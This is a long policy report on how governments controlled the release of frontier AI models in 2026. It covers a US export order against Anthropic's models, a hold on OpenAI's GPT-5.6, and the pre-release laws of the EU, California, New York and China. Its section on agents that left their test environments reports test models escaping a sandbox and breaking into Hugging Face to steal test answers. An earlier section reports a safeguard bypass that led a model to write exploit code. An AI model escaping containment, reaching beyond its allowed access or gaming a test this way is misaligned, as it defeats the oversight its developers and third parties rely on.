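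The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. A developer that planned to give a covered model to banks on 1 July and to the public on 1 August could give the government access on 1 June, two months before the public release.

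Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This does not rule out imposing one under other laws, because the clause covers only Section 3 and another part of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore turn to export law ten days later without contradicting the order, although companies that had read it as a promise of voluntary cooperation had reason to be surprised.

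The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme may miss risks if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Storing sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems could also attract attackers.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to the two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The legal non-profit Protect Democracy says in a *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit, that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

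Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Unlike the other safeguards that outsiders can apply, this one also restricted the company's own staff, because foreign employees lost access. Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Chatham House similarly argues that excluding safety institutes in allied countries weakens the evidence about what a model can do.

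Foreign customers saw that they could quickly lose access to an American model. The European Union was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost the offer days later. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used the episode to warn against relying on a single supplier. Axios reports that the research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

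### Why the government acted

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and about what happened next.

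Rozenshtein summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

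On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor flaws that were already known. It argued that if every company had to recall models over findings like this, nearly all new releases would halt.

Anthropic's own later tests supported its position on the main technical point. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so the government or Amazon could have checked.

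The comparison shows that the Amazon report had not revealed a new ability, so any danger from what Fable 5 had produced also applied to GPT-5.5. The bypass could still have been harmful, because someone might have extended the method to the abilities that set Fable 5 apart. A cautious official could reasonably treat a narrow bypass as a warning of a broader one. But the letter did not include that argument, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills.

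This inconsistency led people to look for other motives. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two besides the bypass. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and the other is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated the order, which made the dispute easier to believe as a motive. But the order came from the Commerce Department, which Hegseth didn't run, and none of this proves why Commerce issued it.

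### How the models came back

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first, approving it on 26 June for a set of American organisations, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This makes sense if the main concern was who used the models, since a short list of known defenders is easier to trust than the public. It fits less well with an order prompted by a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

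Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, that is hard to reconcile with the order.

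Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the decision came after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for partners abroad.

Anthropic published four commitments that day:

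- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposals. Still, the first commitment closely resembles what the executive order had asked developers to do voluntarily, and Anthropic negotiated while two of its best products were under an export order.

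Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic had just lost 18 days of sales, so it has an interest in a scale that would have spared it that loss. But with a shared scale, officials would at least have to state which kind of danger they had found.

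### Is using a model an export?

Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June, allowing lawyers to examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic was therefore under a literal licence requirement for these two models for 18 days, whether or not the wider system is called licensing.

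Export law can apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law may treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. People who use Fable 5 exchange messages with it but never see its weights or code, so Commerce had to treat that exchange as a release of the model.

Its own rules make that difficult. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules on software add to the difficulty. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code.

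Commerce could answer that access lets users copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The comparison with object code weakens this argument, because object code can also be copied laboriously, and that possibility has not been enough to make it a controlled release.

Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would support controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on every use by every foreigner, including a student in Toronto who wants help with an essay. To defend the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate dangerous answers from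 harmless ones, which the parties disputed.

Export law applies most clearly to the weights, because anyone who has them has the model. But an order limited to the weights would have affected only foreign employees with access to them, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale worldwide. The government's strongest legal theory would therefore have justified only a small part of its order.

The two provisions cited in the letter raise further doubts about the order's legal basis. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals of every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems to fit the order better. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export-control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.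 In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible on its face, and more plausible than the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Legion LegalTech challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing that access to a cloud-based model is not a release. The government lifted the controls a week later.

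### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government had asked the company to offer its next model to a short list of trusted partners first, and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. She describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

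Two days later OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as a limited preview. About 20 government-approved organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios story from the time quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The hold had lasted 12 days.

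OpenAI's own framework did not require the restriction. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest of the three, had not crossed the most serious hacking threshold. In tests on two browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said its tests couldn't capture every possible use, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. But it had planned to open access on the first day, so the government's request seems to have been the deciding reason for the restriction.

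The restriction also covered models that less clearly posed a new danger. OpenAI said Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and cost half as much. A cheaper model could help an attacker run thousands of attempts, and all three models improved at hacking when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The government has not publicly said whether this was its concern or whether it simply asked OpenAI to hold back the whole series.

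OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

### An order and a request

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
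| How it acted | Export-control order | Request |
| Known evidence | Amazon's report of a bypass | OpenAI's preview of the models' capabilities |
| Who could not use the models | Everybody, although the order named only foreign nationals | Everyone except about 20 organisations |
| How it ended | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June | The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | 12 days |

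Acting before the release was less disruptive. Companies that had started to build on Fable 5 had to switch models on a Friday evening, while OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-5.5 until the new model arrived. A hold before release can also prevent harm that a recall would come too late to stop, since users keep any attack programs they have already obtained. But some faults appear only after many people start using a model, so a government that acts only before release will miss them.

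The compulsory export order was much easier to challenge than the request. It was a document with a date, a legal basis and a signature, so journalists could publish it, scholars could criticise it and a customer could go to court. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which sounds like less than the customer-by-customer approval Altman described to staff. Outsiders have no official text to check which account is more accurate.

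The request may also have been less voluntary than it looked. It reached OpenAI's staff 12 days after the government forced Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, to take its best models offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order works as an implicit threat against every later model. OpenAI has not said that it felt threatened, and it had its own reasons to cooperate, including a wish to shape the coming framework. But any company answering such a request in late June would have had strong reason to consider what had just happened to Anthropic.

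### The framework finished in August

The executive order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff presented the framework to a group of companies on 4 August, but the administration did not publish it. The executive order classifies the hacking test and its threshold, but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

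Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security storage, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who opened them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. It is unclear how they would resolve a disagreement, or who could tell a developer that the review was over.

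The administration reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers can then examine the safeguards that customers will encounter, and the results are less likely to be out of date by the release. But a finished model is hard to change, a drawback these tests share with those by other invited testers. Thirty days is enough to adjust a classifier, but probably not to correct a tendency that the model acquired early in training.

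The White House's AI vetting plan exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that these models did not yet match the best American closed ones. But testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the plan to open models.

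A voluntary American scheme would do little about Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which matters much less to a developer in Beijing. Smaller American laboratories fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, according to Fortune (2026), and many of them were not present when officials explained the rules.

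Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, and sued on 1 September. The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had taken part in the correspondence.

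More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also called for the framework's publication that month, Semafor reports. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December there was no report that the White House had released it.

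### Is this licensing without a statute?

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and lets the authority stop those that go ahead without it. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built the equivalent of one, because it now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. Congress has passed no law that clearly grants these powers. Protect Democracy likewise told the court that the executive branch was acting without apparent statutory authorisation.

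The Center worries most about abuse. A president could secretly treat one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's. He could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that the administration did any of these things. But because the criteria and the list of partners are secret, outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

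The administration rejects this description. In its executive order, it disclaims licensing and promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". White House spokesman Kush Desai described the policy as collaboration with industry to "balance cutting-edge innovation with national security concerns". When CNBC reported in July that the government was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a White House official replied that it does not provide approvals for private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

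That denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval, unless the official meant only that no law required OpenAI to wait. That may be legally correct, since a company could release a closed model without submitting it and without violating the executive order.

The main disagreement is over what would happen to that company. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused a request in June, and the export order followed. One case does not establish a system, particularly when the government backed down within three weeks, but it gives other developers a reason to treat a request as more than a request. The clearest evidence that companies can safely refuse would be a company that declined to submit a covered model, launched it and suffered no retaliation.

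"De facto licensing" describes what happened in June fairly well. It is harder to know how well it describes the months since August, because the reviews are confidential. The term would be too strong for a framework under which officials only test models and give advice. The White House could settle much of the argument by publishing the framework's text.

### The case for an emergency power

Many critics of the June order still think the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. If a criminal group found a bypass on a Friday night that let anyone use a popular model to attack hospitals, and the developer insisted on waiting until Monday because it feared losing sales, somebody outside the company would need the authority to act that night. Passing a law would take too long, and a voluntary framework wouldn't work if the company refused to cooperate.

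Anthropic said on 12 June, while complying with the order, that it supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments. Days earlier, Amodei had argued for such a power where outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if the government had to disclose them, courts could review them and, perhaps, Congress could override them. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Froman is more concerned about the lack of any comprehensive law, and thinks the government will keep stretching export controls and supply-chain rules without one.

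A temporary power could still be misused. A few weeks offline can do lasting damage to a company competing closely with others, and judges tend to defer to claims about national security. Publishing the details of an unfixed bypass would help attackers, so the government could announce the order and its legal basis immediately and give the technical evidence to the company and a judge in private.

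The June case suggests that the government should have to run the same test on other public models before ordering a recall, or within a few days of the order if the danger is urgent. This would take little effort. If the other models produce the same result, withdrawing only one model protects almost nobody. Officials could still act on a fear that the bypass would lead to something worse, but they would have to say so and provide evidence. If the order also expired after a week unless a judge renewed it, Commerce would have had to make that case to a judge by 19 June, and Anthropic could have presented its comparison with Haiku 4.5 at the hearing.

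## What do laws require before a model is released?

The US government used export law against Anthropic in June 2026 because no federal statute governed the release of frontier models. The European Union, China and several American states have such rules. Most of these rules require a developer to assess its model and report the results by launch day, but not to wait for permission. China comes closest to requiring permission. Since August, the European Commission has been able to order a model off the market.

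### The European sequence

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The dangers listed in the Commission's press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over a model.

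The developer must first notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach the threshold. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. Developers plan training runs in advance, so the notice should arrive well before launch.

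The Act also requires developers to test the model for risks, including by attacking it, to reduce the risks they find, and to protect the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, though Meta declined. Companies that haven't signed must show in another way that they comply with the Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could follow the Code. Its imaginary developer starts assessing risks when pre-training starts, runs lighter tests each time the model's effective computing power doubles, and completes a full assessment before launch. It releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable by criteria it wrote itself.

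The developer then describes all this in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the Code, the report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report straight away. A company that launched on Monday 1 June could deliver the full report on 22 June, three weeks after customers began using the model. The developer does not have to wait for a reply to either version.

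### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It lists its powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

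The power to demand access matters because the Commission previously had to ask. In spring 2026 it met Anthropic several times without getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can now demand the weights, the source code and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the evaluators. These terms are much stronger than those METR and other invited testers usually get. The AI Office may struggle to use these powers often, since only about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

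Under the same regulation, the Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This is the closest thing in European law to a veto on release. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. It could in principle use this power before a launch, based on the notification and any information the developer had given it since.

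The Commission can use this power only if it finds a breach. A developer could follow every procedure and still build a dangerous model, and the Commission would then have to argue that the developer had failed to reduce the risk enough. An order would directly protect only Europeans. The developer could release the model everywhere else on the same day, and if it published the weights, Europeans could download them from abroad.

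### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework. It must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. The report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risks, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report, but a developer of a covered model risks a penalty if it publishes the card weeks after the launch, as several companies did in 2025. A limited release to partners counts as deployment, because they are third parties using the model.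 Giving outsiders the model mainly for evaluation doesn't count.

Nobody in the state government reviews the report before launch. The Attorney General can sue afterwards, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million.

SB 53 gives company promises some legal force. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if the framework forbids a launch without certain protections, launching without them is a violation. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that loosened its framework eight days before a launch, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, could publish its reasons up to 22 days after the launch.

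The final form of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and applies from January 2027. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that New York, unlike California, requires developers to register, which helps the state know whom it is regulating, but that it lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. New York is also creating an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

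Both states considered prohibiting the release of some models. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this rule. California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, had a similar clause, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Even under these clauses, the developer would have decided first whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state would have had to sue if it disagreed.

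### China's filing and security assessment

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

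Although this is formally a filing rather than a licence, the regulator's local and national offices examine the application and question the model themselves. A provider needs a filing number before it can open the service to the public, so officials can delay a launch by withholding the number.

The assessment mainly tests the content of the model's answers. A 2024 technical standard called for providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and show that at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. Its risk list covered political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights, and a model could pass even if it was very good at writing cyberattacks.

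The measures also don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. They cover Moonshot AI's chatbot more clearly than its decision to let people abroad download the weights of Kimi K3.

| Law | What triggers it | What is due by launch | Who checks | Can anyone refuse? | Incident deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | Notification, risk assessment and at least an interim Model Report | The AI Office | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
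| California, SB 53 | Deploying a model trained with over $10^{26}$ operations | Published framework and transparency report | The Attorney General, afterwards | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus registration | The new state office and the Attorney General | No | 72 hours |
| China, Interim Measures | Offering an influential AI service to the public | Security assessment and filing | The Cyberspace Administration | In practice, yes | Providers must report illegal content, with no fixed number of days |

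Under an approval system, a developer cannot release a model until the authority approves it. Only China's system works this way. In the EU and California, a developer can launch on time even if no official looks at the model's paperwork. The European Commission can stop a release, but it has to decide to act, gather evidence and defend its order. That may be enough for a flagrant case, but it is a poor safeguard against a danger that nobody outside the company has noticed.

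### Agents that left their test environments

In summer 2026, models caused harm during testing, before a release could trigger these duties. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agent was its own.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers and placed the models in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any person telling them to. Claude models also got into three outside organisations during tests, but only after a set-up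 mistake had left them online.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue. If so, an earlier duty to report warning signs might have helped more than a duty to report the break-in.

American state law may not have required OpenAI to report even the break-in. California, New York and Illinois use the same four definitions of a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena point out that three of these definitions require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did get around controls, but it is unclear whether they hid what they were doing, and breaking in to steal test answers is far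 less serious than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that California counts as catastrophic.

Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether such conditions apply. They would require companies to report surprising behaviour and security failures even if nobody was hurt. This seems right because reporting takes so little work. In California, a report need only give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

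European law is broader. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. The Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that future incidents may fall outside it.

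### Does European law cover a model nobody has released?

The doubt arises because the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Huxiu argues that this exclusion creates a structural gap, because the duties to test and document a model may never apply if the developer doesn't intend to release it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

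Andrš argues that the Act may still cover such models. Kwon and Casper likewise note that it applies when a company puts a system into service for its "own use", and that one of its research exemptions covers only systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. A model that writes a company's production code or handles its customers' data is not used solely for that purpose. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways the Act could cover internal deployment, along with several objections.

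Testing is harder to bring within the Act than everyday internal use, because another exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act uses to mean trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The escape reached real servers at Hugging Face, but nobody planned it, so it doesn't fit that description.

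The Commission may have a better argument in its guidelines, which METR quotes. They treat all development from one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, before and after it goes on the market. If OpenAI's internal model came from the same run as a product already on sale in Europe, OpenAI's duty to assess risks may have covered it all along. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, had reached customers before the break-in became public, so the exemption is also a weaker defence for that model's part in the incident.

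Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the Commission's first reported use of its powers, a set of requests for information that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in late August. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. These covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring.

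Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

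The outcome will affect how developers behave. If the research exemption covers incidents like these, a company has fewer legal duties for a model it keeps in-house, even if that model is more capable and has fewer safeguards than any model it sells.

### What California asks about internal use

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its protections before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

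Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in this approach, which New York shares. Neither law defines "extensively". The state receives a summary without the underlying test data and cannot independently check it. An internal model can also change many times between reports as staff retrain it and connect it to new tools, with no launch date to prompt a new assessment.

Arnold and Llerena add that a duty to report assessments can discourage companies from making them, unless the law sets a minimum standard. California's framework requirement reduces this problem because a company that promises to assess internal risks must do so. But the company decides how thorough the assessment will be.

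Under these duties, officials could still learn of a dangerous internal model months before the public does. But the duties don't give the Office of Emergency Services any power to restrict the model, and Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws limit whom officials can tell. An agency that deals mostly with fires and earthquakes may have little use for a summary it can't share with someone who has the expertise to act on it.

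### Proposals for approval before release

People who want a stronger system often compare AI with medicines, which a company can't sell until a regulator has accepted evidence that they are safe and effective. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must submit detailed plans and results before and during trials, so the regulator is involved long before a sale. A similar system for AI would need agreed tests with a clear pass mark, enough independent people to run them, and a product that changes little after approval. AI has none of these yet. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes a shortage of qualified evaluators and a lack of agreed methods, so one regulator can't easily reuse a report written for another. Developers also keep changing their models after launch. Supporters of approval, who included Sam Altman when he proposed a licensing agency to the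 US Senate in 2023, think someone outside the company should judge the most powerful models before release. Critics reply that approval would delay useful products and favour large companies that can afford the process. They also argue that regulators tend to be too cautious, because people blame them for harm from products they approved but rarely for benefits lost through delay. The lack of reliable tests is the most serious practical objection to approval, but it also weakens a developer's own claim that its model is safe to launch.

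In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, comes closest to creating such a power. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced models for dangers such as scheming and loss of control, and could demand their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did.

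The bill would require developers to take part before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could release the model even if the results were alarming. The department would also have to propose a permanent system to Congress, which could include licensing. Congress has not enacted the bill. Kwon and Casper note that its enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system externally. Those provisions would not have covered the internal model that played the largest part in the Hugging Face break-in.
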